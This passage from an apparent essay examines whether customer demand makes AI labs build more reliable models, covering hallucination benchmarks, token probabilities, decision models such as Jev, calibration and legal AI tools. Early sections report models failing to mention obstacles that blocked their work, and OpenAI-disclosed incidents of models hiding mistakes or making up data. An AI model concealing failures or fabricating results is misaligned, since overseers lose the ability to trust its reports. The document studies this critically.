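The figures in the second column are higher because one answer can contain many claims. The share of answers with a major error fell by about a fifth from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Aigazine describes a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30 to 40 percent, but it compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, which was worse than GPT-5. About one in 17 of GPT-5.2's answers still contained a major error, though the grading model may have missed some errors or flagged true statements.

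OpenAI later emphasized a different measure. The hallucination sections of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report only tests on cases that users had flagged. These cases are harder than typical conversations, so their error rates can't simply be added to the table above. For its GPT-5.6 tests of disallowed content, OpenAI also warns against comparing scores from different reports, because its graders and datasets change.

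The flagged cases also give complaints one definite route to a lab, since a user who reports a false answer may be contributing to the test that OpenAI runs on its next model. But users can flag only the errors they notice, so a model could do well on this test and still make errors that nobody catches.

In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the model before it. According to Candid.Technology, o3 made more claims overall, both accurate and invented, and OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why. Fable 5.1 showed the same pattern on AA-Omniscience a year later. OpenAI presented GPT-5, its next major release, as a correction and listed reduced hallucinations first among its advances. A company probably wouldn't advertise that unless it thought customers cared, but GPT-5 still guessed on 81% of the hard questions it couldn't answer correctly.

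For agents, honesty also means reporting what went wrong. An agent that can't open a file might say so, or it might work around the gap and hand over a result that looks finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* includes tests for deception in coding and for what the model does when its search tool is broken, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's November 2026 release announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

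Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, found something similar. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software code because it was more likely to omit key facts. Omitting a fact isn't the same as hiding a failure, and a model might omit more facts because its answers are shorter, not because it is less honest. But both results concern information a supervisor would need, and neither would affect a hallucination rate, which counts false statements rather than omissions.

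OpenAI has also started publishing individual cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data. In September 2026 it described six and set out how it would report future incidents, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). These cases show that models with better test scores still conceal errors, but not whether the problem is growing, since the number of cases depends on how hard the company looks and what it chooses to publish.

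### Why the trend can't identify its cause

Even if hallucination rates had fallen steadily for every lab's models, customer demand would be only one of several possible explanations.

Scale is the easiest to check. Among models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Anthropic's record fits that finding well. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, wrong answers fell from about 31 per 100 questions to 17, while the hallucination rate stayed at about 50%. The newer model had fewer gaps in its knowledge to fill with guesses. Scale could have produced that improvement without any pressure from customers, but it can't account for Gemini 4 Carbon. Given that model's accuracy, a 50% hallucination rate would have meant 21 wrong answers per 100 questions. It gave 5, so Google must have changed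 how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

Search tools can't have helped directly on AA-Omniscience, which doesn't allow them. They could well have helped on OpenAI's more typical prompts if the models could search. They may also have given labs an indirect reason to train for caution, since a model has to detect that it lacks an answer before it can search for one. Jackson and colleagues make this argument and suggest that small, cautious models may suit systems that pass hard questions to external tools. Google has an obvious interest in models that search when they need to, which might explain its lead just as well as business demand does.

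Labs also need dependable agents for their own work and products. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes a test of whether a model can finish a task without overwriting the user's changes. OpenAI had kept earlier models careful partly by adding cautious instructions, and it trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them "while improving autonomy". GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (a score of 0.83 against 0.88) and did equally well on the combined measure of avoiding damage and completing the task (0.44 for both). OpenAI worked on reliability here so that the model could act more freely, but customers who buy agents want that too, so this motive can't be cleanly separated from demand.

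Regulation would tend to push all labs that sell in the same countries in the same direction. It could explain a general decline in guessing, but it doesn't explain well why one lab was at 4% and another at 59% in the same season. Researchers' values could explain such differences, because labs have different staff and priorities. But the timing at OpenAI fits this explanation poorly. Three of the company's current or former researchers argued in a September 2025 preprint that the field should stop rewarding guesses, and ten months later the company released GPT-5.6 Sol, which guessed 92% of the time when it lacked the answer. Their argument may have needed a full training cycle to take effect, or it may have had little to do with the later improvement.

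Models may guess less partly because of the test itself. Once Artificial Analysis began publishing hallucination rates, a lab could train its models to abstain on this kind of question. Models score almost the same on the public and private questions, so they probably didn't just memorise published answers. But training a model to say "I don't know" to obscure factual questions would improve its score on both sets. If labs did this because buyers read the ranking, it would still be a response to demand, but it wouldn't guarantee that the models are more cautious in office work.

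These causes can also overlap in a way that no trend would reveal. Suppose customer complaints alone would have persuaded a lab to halve its model's guessing, and its need for reliable agents alone would have done the same. Both explanations of the drop would be true, but removing either cause would not have changed it. To learn whether demand matters at the margin, a researcher has to find cases in which the causes would push a lab toward different choices.

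Comparing a lab's business models with its consumer models would be a natural way to test whether customer demand reduced guessing, but labs mostly sell the same underlying models to both groups. Evidence that a lab gave up some accuracy to reduce guessing would also help. GPT-6 Astra's guessing fell while its accuracy rose, so the published figures don't show that OpenAI made such a sacrifice to please cautious buyers, although the model might have scored higher still if it had guessed more. Records of launch decisions would be better evidence than either. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to hold back a release. A published case of OpenAI delaying a model because business customers had complained of false answers would show that customer demand affected its decisions, which a decline in guessing can't show by itself.

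## Product records: probabilities and confidence scores in commercial APIs

Every language model computes how likely each possible next word is, so a lab that wants to sell a confidence signal can start with numbers it already has. For several years, most frontier labs released these numbers for only some of their models or for none. In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for answers the customer has listed in advance. Three weeks later OpenAI had a similar product in public testing.

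### From token probabilities to a confidence score

An API, the interface through which a customer's software uses a model, can return the probability the model gave to each token (word or word fragment) it chose. The API usually returns the natural logarithm of that probability, called a "logprob". A logprob of −0.105 is a probability of about 90%.

Suppose the lawyer with the lease dispute asks when the lease ends, and the answer takes three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 95% and 90%. A developer who wants the probability of the whole answer multiplies them and gets 51%. Another, who doesn't want to penalise long answers, takes the geometric mean and gets 80%. Either developer might show the lawyer the result as "confidence" without having measured how often such answers are right.

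A token probability covers the wording as well as the claim. A model could be 90% sure that the lease ends on 31 March but divide that 90% among "31 March", "March 31" and "the last day of March", so the phrase it picks looks doubtful. An invented precedent can instead look too certain. The model may choose the first word of the case name almost at random, then produce the rest with near certainty because it is completing a familiar pattern. Tahir (2026), in *Build your own decision model*, warns that without further training these numbers probably reflect the model's certainty about the next token, not the chance that its answer is correct.

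Reasoning models add another problem because they write out long working before they answer, and the final answer mostly copies its conclusion. The answer's token probability can therefore be close to 100% even if a second attempt would have reached a different conclusion. A developer can run the model several times and count how often the answers agree, but then pays for every run.

Token probabilities are easier to interpret when the model has to choose from a list. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) did this with two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They labelled each option with a single-token code, such as A or B, and told the model to reply with only the code. If the model gives A 54%, B 27%, C 9% and all other tokens 10%, dropping the other tokens and dividing by 0.9 makes the three options 60%,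 30% and 10%. Dropping the other tokens discarded little probability in their tests, since both models typically put more than 99% on the valid codes.

Probabilities read from labels still depend on the labels' names and order, as the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) notes. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) review a test on Jev in which researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two definitions. Jev's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones fell from 0.815 to 0.581, where 0.5 is chance. It had been relying partly on the options' names, not only on their definitions.

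### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report of 2023 contains the best-known example of training that worsens calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but much less well after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

The way models are trained could explain this. Suppose A is the right answer to a certain kind of question 70% of the time. Pretraining rewards a model for giving A a probability of 70%. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one rewards the model for answering A every time. This moves the token probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 70% of the time. The token probability then shows how likely the model is to write A, which is no longer the same as how likely A is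 to be true.

Newer tests show that calibration varies a lot among post-trained models. Deußer and colleagues measured the expected calibration error of two open-weight models that had gone through post-training. This metric groups answers by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual accuracy in each group. Qwen3.8-27B had an error of 0.063 on multiple-choice questions, which is fairly small. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B had an error of 0.208, because it gave its answers an average probability of 94% and got 73% of them right. Deußer and colleagues didn't measure the same models before post-training, so we don't know how much of Gemma's overconfidence came from it.

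A lab can also train for calibration directly, by rewarding a model for stating 70% when it is right 70% of the time. TypeSafe says it trained Jev with a method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but it hasn't published the reward or the data. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the best models of this kind matched reasoning models in accuracy and were better calibrated than every text-writing model in the comparison. Jev had an accuracy of 78% and a calibration error of 0.053. Intern-Decision-2B, a small open model, had a lower calibration error of 0.021 but an accuracy of only 56%, so a buyer who looked at calibration alone would pick the less accurate model.

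### Which labs have released token probabilities

OpenAI's first commercial API, in 2020, returned log probabilities (logprobs) for the text GPT-3 generated and for the most likely alternatives. OpenAI added the model behind ChatGPT to the API in March 2023 without logprobs, then made them available that December. It left them out again for o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. By the release of GPT-5.2 in late 2025, developers could get logprobs only with reasoning turned off.

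By the end of 2025, Google returned logprobs for some Gemini models, and xAI's API had an option for them much like OpenAI's. Anthropic's API did not offer them. Companies that host open-weight models usually offered them, and anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can read every probability it computes.

In autumn 2026, Deußer and colleagues still described a text-writing model's probability for its answer as "usually unavailable or unreliable". Customers can instead ask such a model to write down a percentage, which works better than one might expect. In a study of social-science annotation that Tang and Zheng review, Jev was better calibrated than most language models' stated percentages, but worse than those of the best three. Some of the cheap language models also became better calibrated than Jev after the researchers fitted a single correction to them.

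So Anthropic's customers do have some confidence signal. But Anthropic, the lab that says the most about careful business customers, was the one that offered no token probabilities. If those customers had pressed hard for them, we would expect Anthropic to have released at least some.

### Reasons for withholding them

Labs have a good commercial reason to be careful about sharing probabilities, which make a model easier to copy. A rival training its own model on the outputs learns more from each request if it gets the probabilities of alternative words as well as the text.

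The probabilities an API returns can even reveal part of a model's internals. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used only ordinary API access to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models. This layer expands a few thousand internal numbers into scores for tens of thousands of tokens, so the scores can't vary freely, and their pattern contains information about the layer. All the other layers stayed hidden, so the result was far from a working copy, but OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

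TypeSafe has the same worry, even though it sells probabilities. Its customer agreement forbids using Jev's output to train an imitator. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of Jev, therefore publishes only the probability of the option Jev chose. Withholding the other probabilities protects TypeSafe's business but makes it harder for outsiders to recheck the audit.

The risk of copying depends on how much a lab releases. Jev returns probabilities rounded to two decimals for at most 255 options that the customer has named, which reveals much less than precise scores for a whole vocabulary. Fear of copying better explains why a lab would withhold raw logprobs than why it would offer no confidence signal at all.

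### The autumn of decision models

A decision model picks from fixed options and returns a probability for its answer instead of writing text. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a customer who writes that their payouts have failed for three days and their rent is due tomorrow. The software sends this message to the model once, with three questions: which team should handle it, whether it is urgent, and how upset the customer is. The model returns a probability for each team, for "yes" on urgency, and for each level of annoyance.

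Jev, which TypeSafe launched on 15 September 2026, also returns a "confidence" for choices like the first one. Developers could easily mistake this number for the chance of being right. If the most likely of K options has probability p, the confidence is (Kp − 1)/(K − 1), which is 0 for a pure guess and 1 for certainty. A probability of 60% therefore becomes a confidence of 0.20 with two options and 0.47 with four.

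TypeSafe charges 4.2 cents per million input tokens for Jev and nothing for output. Deußer and colleagues sent it 346,009 requests for less than $10.

On 9 October, TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) announced $870 million of new funding at a valuation of $7.5 billion and said that a third of the Fortune 500 were using Jev. That count could include companies where a single engineer tried it. Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, relays a Bloomberg report that the company has about 20 employees and processes trillions of tokens a day, but hasn't disclosed its revenue. At the list price, a trillion tokens a day would bring in $42,000 a day, or about $15 million a year. Five trillion a day would bring in about $77 million a year, roughly 1% of the valuation. The funding is therefore stronger evidence of what investors expect buyers to want than of what buyers have already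 paid for.

OpenAI released a test version of its Decisions API on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) calls it "Jev-style" and says it supports the same three types of question, at 10 cents per million tokens. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's language models. Microsoft followed in November with Microsoft-Decision-1, and Cloudflare, Perplexity and Liquid AI also have their own models. By default, Artificial Analysis' ranking of decision models shows 18 models from 13 companies, including Google but not Anthropic.

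This is the quickest apparent response to a market so far. The fall in false answers could have come simply from larger models, but OpenAI didn't need a scientific advance to sell probabilities for fixed options. Tahir shows how to build a rough version by restricting a small open model to five letters, and *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) argues that ordinary language models are already decision models of this kind. OpenAI could probably have sold such a product years earlier, but it did so just after a start-up had found eager customers. It's fairly likely, though, that OpenAI began work before Jev appeared, because it launched only three weeks later.

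### The Decision Score

A ranking based on accuracy would give these companies no reason to get their probabilities right. Artificial Analysis instead uses what it calls the Decision Score for 85% of its ranking:

score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

| Probability p | Score if right | Score if wrong |
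|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.7 | 95.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.9 | 99.5 | 9.5 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 |

Raising a model's stated probability from 0.9 to 1 adds half a point to its score when its answer is right and subtracts 9.5 points when it is wrong, so the change raises its average score only if the model is right more than 95% of the time. More generally, a model whose answers are right with probability q gets its highest average score, 50 × (1 + q²), when its stated probability is q. Any other stated probability lowers that average by 50 times the square of its difference from q.

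Because of the squared term, moderate overconfidence lowers the score only slightly. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 65 of them right, a model that gives every answer 80% scores 70.0 on average, and one that gives every answer 65% scores 71.1. The calibrated model that gives 60 of them 95% and the rest 20% scores 77.9. Fixing the overconfidence therefore adds about one point, while sorting the good answers from the bad ones, which is also what a reviewer needs, adds nearly seven more.

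Artificial Analysis describes the score as the payoff from using the answer when p is above a threshold and sending the question elsewhere when it is below, averaged over all thresholds. The formula follows if a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and a question sent elsewhere the threshold itself. If p is 0.9 and the answer is right, the customer uses it at the 90% of thresholds below 0.9 and gets 1 each time. At the other 10%, the customer sends the question elsewhere and gets 0.95 on average. The weighted average is 0.995, or 99.5 on the 100-point scale. If the answer is wrong, using it earns 0, so the score is 9.5.

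The score is the same whether "elsewhere" means a person or a larger model. Still, this scoring is very different from the company's main ranking of language models, where avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. The people who compare products began to grade the probability once it became the product.

### Can buyers trust the probabilities?

In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) tested six decision models on 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment leasing. People had already marked each log as a pass or a failure. Failures included botched bookings and cases the agent should have handed over to a human. For each log, each model gave a probability that it contained a failure.

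By default, the APIs flag a log when this probability reaches 0.5, and Husain and Saha warn developers not to accept that threshold without checking it. They describe a hypothetical model that gives every failure a probability of 0.40 and every good log 0.10. It would make no mistakes with a threshold of 0.30, but would miss every failure with the default. Its probabilities would also be badly wrong, since every log at 0.40 is a failure. A score can therefore separate failures from good logs perfectly without being a usable estimate of risk.

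They then looked for thresholds at which at least 80% of flagged logs were real failures and the model caught at least 80% of all failures. They found such thresholds for OpenAI's model, Perplexity's model and the larger of Liquid's two models, but not for Jev, Cloudflare's model or Liquid's smaller one. With only 100 logs, some of that difference could be due to chance. Husain and Saha treat calibration as a further step that makes the scores more useful as estimates of confidence when a developer has to decide whether to act on them.

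Larger tests show why that step matters. Deußer and colleagues found Jev well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, with an error of 0.028 over nearly 280,000 answers, though it leaned towards overconfidence on 20 of 22 datasets. It did worse on yes/no questions. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev's judgments of search results with human assessors'.

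| Test of Jev | Jev's probability | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Bank messages (Islam) | 1.0 | 97.5% |
| Bank messages (Islam) | 0.6 to 0.7 | 44% |
| Relevance of search results (Zhuang and colleagues) | above 0.9 | 66% |
| Single yes/no questions (Deußer and colleagues) | 0.47 on average | 52% |
| Many yes/no questions about one text (Deußer and colleagues) | 0.21 on average | 4% |

No vendor could fix all of this in advance. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, points out that calibration depends on the customer's data as well as on the model. Suppose half of one company's email is spam and a tenth of another's, and that spam looks the same at both. A message with a 70% chance of being spam at the first company (odds of 7 to 3) has about a 21% chance at the second (odds of 7 to 27), because the overall odds of spam are nine times lower there. Jev gives both companies the same number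 for the same message, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

The wording of the question also affects calibration. *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026) reports that one ordinary model's calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.231 on the same data when the question matched the definition of relevance behind the human labels.

Customers can correct the probabilities themselves if they have a set of known correct answers. Zhuang and colleagues converted each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplied it by one constant, added another, and converted it back. In a hypothetical example, constants of 0.7 and −0.9 turn a probability of 0.9 into 0.65. They fitted the constants on 2,257 human judgments from one year's test, and the correction removed much of the error on a later test with a different collection of texts. Islam cut the error by a third using a simpler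 correction with one constant and just 50 labelled messages.

A bank that knows where each message should have gone can easily produce fifty labels, but labels are much harder to get for a summary of forty contracts that nobody will reread. Most customers who can correct a confidence signal could have found the errors themselves, given enough time.

### What the buyers use it for

People clearly buy products that come with a confidence signal, but it is less clear that they pay for the signal itself. Decision models cost less than language models and respond faster, so a company might choose one for those reasons and ignore the probabilities. A vendor would have to sell the same model with and without probabilities, at different prices, to find out whether customers pay for them.

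The customers OpenAI quotes in its announcement mostly talk about speed. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a summary by Newsroom America, five companies reported gains, and all five mentioned faster responses. One of them, the document company Box, said it sends lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses the API's scores to judge the risk of an agent's commands before the agent runs them to fix a problem by itself, and no person takes part in that check.

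The vendors also advertise automation. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) opens with the many small decisions that applications and agents make. TypeSafe calls its business "infrastructure for automation". According to Yang, its chief executive, Diogo Almeida, told Bloomberg that a model which is brilliant 95% of the time and a fool the other 5% is useless in automated production. He wants models reliable enough to run without anyone watching. Microsoft's product falls somewhere between automation and human oversight. In *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, Kim and Qardahji (2026) present it as an automatic judge of whether an agent followed a policy or finished its task, which leaves the individual cases to the model even if a person reads the totals.

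Ling, Xue and Ye (2026), in *Jev in the Wild*, examined 2,170 public software projects that used Jev within a week of its launch. They counted 82 (3.8%) under "Review & Approval" but don't report how many involve a human reviewer. Another 250 (11.5%) dealt with routing and automation, and 227 (10.5%) were games and simulations. The routing and automation projects had 41% of all the GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, but some were popular before they added Jev. Public code from the first week also overrepresents hobbyists and wouldn't include a hospital's review system.

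Tang and Zheng read 28 early papers on decision models and recorded what happened to low-confidence cases. Five studies sent them to a stronger language model, and one, on police reports of car crashes, sent them to people. Another planned for human review but didn't try it, and most of the rest reported no such arrangement. These are research projects from the first nine days after Jev's launch, so they show what developers thought of first, not what companies have settled on.

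A company can save money by sending only the cases a model is unsure about to a larger model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), one of the studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed, tested this by accepting Jev's confident verdicts and passing the others to GPT-6 Astra. The combination scored 92.5, against 93.1 for GPT-6 Astra alone, at 57% of the cost. Human reviewers cost far more per case, so a company needs a particular reason to use them.

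Where a company does use the probabilities, they can save a lot of reading. On the bank messages, Deußer and colleagues found that Jev was right 79.7% of the time overall and 96.3% of the time on the half it was most confident about. Out of 100 messages, about 20 would be wrong, and a clerk who read only the less confident half would see about 18 of those and miss the other two. Whether the clerk would recognise the 18 as errors is a question for experiments on oversight.

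If a system sends only doubtful answers for review, confident errors get through, and a second model may not help with those. Tang and Zheng describe a study of automated grading in which other language models reviewed Jev's most confident mistakes and repeated the wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also had experts check a random sample of answers with high scores, which could catch such errors.

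## Cited sources: the case of legal research and AI search

A citation lets readers check an answer even if they don't know how likely it is to be right. Law should be the best place to see whether demand for checkable answers changes what labs build. A false precedent can lose a case, opposing counsel has a strong incentive to look it up, and judges punish lawyers who cite cases that don't exist. If customer demand doesn't push labs toward reliability here, it is unlikely to do so where buyers suffer less from errors or discover them later.

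### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. The database, which covers the whole world, grew from 1,545 entries on 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) to 2,334 in late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found that the United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 entries on 10 October, or about two thirds.

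The database counts decisions rather than filings. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list omits fake cases that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the total can't be turned into an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

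Most of the people caught were representing themselves, so they aren't the professional buyers that the optimistic claim is about. Vaquill counted 885 US entries for this group and 587 involving lawyers. Lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most decisions don't identify the tool. Of the 117 lawyers' entries that name one, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

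The flow of new cases may now be slowing. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. The fourth-quarter figure will rise because the quarter had five weeks left and because some cases are added late. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the additions must date from before October. The counts for the earlier quarters are more complete, and they fell while lawyers were using AI more. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year before. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking more, or judges may have stopped writing about every fake they find.

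A Delaware case shows how an error can survive a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. The plaintiffs' brief cited real cases, but in January 2026 the defendants told the court that it contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the brief and hadn't verified its citations. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had rules for using the technology and had trained over 200 of its staff. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and didn't penalise the firm.

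That amount is typical. Among the US lawyers' entries with a dollar figure, Vaquill found a median of $3,000, or ten hours' work at $300 an hour. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case where lawyers had deleted fake citations but left the statements of law in place. Some courts also impose other penalties. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. But for most lawyers, the fine alone is a modest reason to read every case, especially if they expect not to be caught.

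### What the legal vendors built

Legal publishers responded to invented cases mainly with retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software searches a legal database for documents relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. A model working from memory may give a plausible but wrong year for a little-known case, whereas a model using RAG can take the year from the case record.

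Researchers, many of them at Facebook, described retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, and its rival LexisNexis then built legal versions, combining their own databases and search software with a frontier lab's model. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research appeared to run on OpenAI's GPT-4. Thomson Reuters had paid $650 million for Casetext, a company that built legal research tools on GPT-4. The purchase is strong evidence that Thomson Reuters expected lawyers to pay for trustworthy answers, though the money went to a company using the model rather than to the lab that made it.

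The publishers also linked statements in the answer to their sources, so that a lawyer could open the case and read it. And they could draw on older tools for checking citations, such as Westlaw's KeyCite, which predates ChatGPT by decades and flags cases that later courts have overruled.

Newer checkers compare a finished brief with court records. The nonprofit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools of this kind, and Charlotin has built one called Pelaikan. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested how well a language model could do the job, using excerpts from real briefs with inserted errors and some false case summaries that models had written. GPT-5, which was given search tools to investigate each of 1,300 excerpts, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms (the F1 score) was only 55.0%.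 This implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a lawyer using such a checker would still have to look up everything it flagged. It caught only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because it lacked access to the page numbers.

### The Stanford test

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these claims in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy were about law that varies by place or time, such as points on which appeals courts disagree. Another 22 contained a false assumption,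 and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. This definition covers more than invented cases, and it suits a lawyer's needs better. They called an answer incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without a source. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

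| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often overall, but Ask Practical Law's full answers were wrong more than twice as often as Lexis's. Westlaw's answers had more chances to contain an error because they were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis.

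All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. The comparison somewhat favors the tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". That instruction made GPT-4 cite cases as the legal tools do, but probably also made it guess more.

Most of the remaining errors were hard to see. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in a case about repaying fraudulent loans. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. Both cases were real and the links would have worked, so a lawyer who checked only whether the case existed would have missed the error.

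One of Westlaw's safeguards may have made its tool's answers harder to check. The tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations after writing the text and left out any case that KeyCite had flagged. If so, the safeguard removed the sources for the claims most likely to be false.

### The vendors' reply

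Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each result, found about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, suggested that the study included types of questions the company rarely or never sees. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer, in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate.

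Unusual questions can explain only part of the gap. The tools were most accurate on questions with false assumptions, which are probably the least like ordinary research, and less accurate on the categories closest to lawyers' work. But exam questions and unsettled points of law may be harder than the questions lawyers research on a typical day, and Thomson Reuters' figure may be accurate for its own sample. Outsiders can't check, because the company didn't publish the questions. It had also refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times, and granted it only after they released their first results.

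The reply also contains unusually direct evidence about demand. Dahn writes that customers who tried the tool before its launch were extraordinarily positive "even when they found inaccuracies themselves", because it saved them hours. Thomson Reuters told them that the tool made mistakes and should be used only to speed up their research, and they still wanted it. A supplier with customers like these has less reason to delay a product to reduce its errors. Dahn was promoting the product, but this remark weakens the company's claims about accuracy, so he had little reason to invent it.

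In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn proposed replacing the word "hallucinations" with "errors" or "inaccuracies", since people often take "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication and the broader terms cover more of what can go wrong. LexisNexis instead narrowed its promise when it released a second version, saying that it didn't promise perfection, only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations. A link to a real but irrelevant case satisfies that promise. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, which summarises a review by Charlotin, most vendors overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

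### Newer tests of legal tools

The products have changed since 2024, so those error rates are out of date. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), also from Stanford, tested newer features that compare the laws of all fifty states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people collect benefits while starting a business. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis's 64%, compared with the 50% that answering yes to every question would have scored.

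Westlaw's product found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis's found only 29% of the laws, but 69% of its yes answers were right. Citations help a lawyer catch wrong yes answers, because each comes with a statute to read, but not missed laws, which have no citation.

A research tool called STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped develop, scored 83%. It keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references, which ordinary retrieval tends to separate. The researchers raised STARA's score to 92% after finding that the government lawyers who compiled the answer key had missed some laws. They didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools, so those tools' true scores might also differ. Westlaw also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

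On more ordinary research questions, AI did much better. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 200 questions to three legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. LawNext (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of each other and beat the lawyers. Alexi, one of the vendors, says it scored 80% to the lawyers' 71% and was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law. On this test, a general chatbot nearly matched specialist products on overall quality, and the specialists' advantage lay more in their sources. *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing from the test, so it doesn't show whether Westlaw and Lexis had improved.

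### What the labs' citation features guarantee

Frontier labs eventually built some of these parts into their own products. Anthropic added a feature called Citations to its API in January 2025. A developer supplies documents, the system divides them into passages, and Claude marks which passages each part of its answer relies on. The API copies the quoted words directly from the document, so Claude doesn't have to reproduce them.

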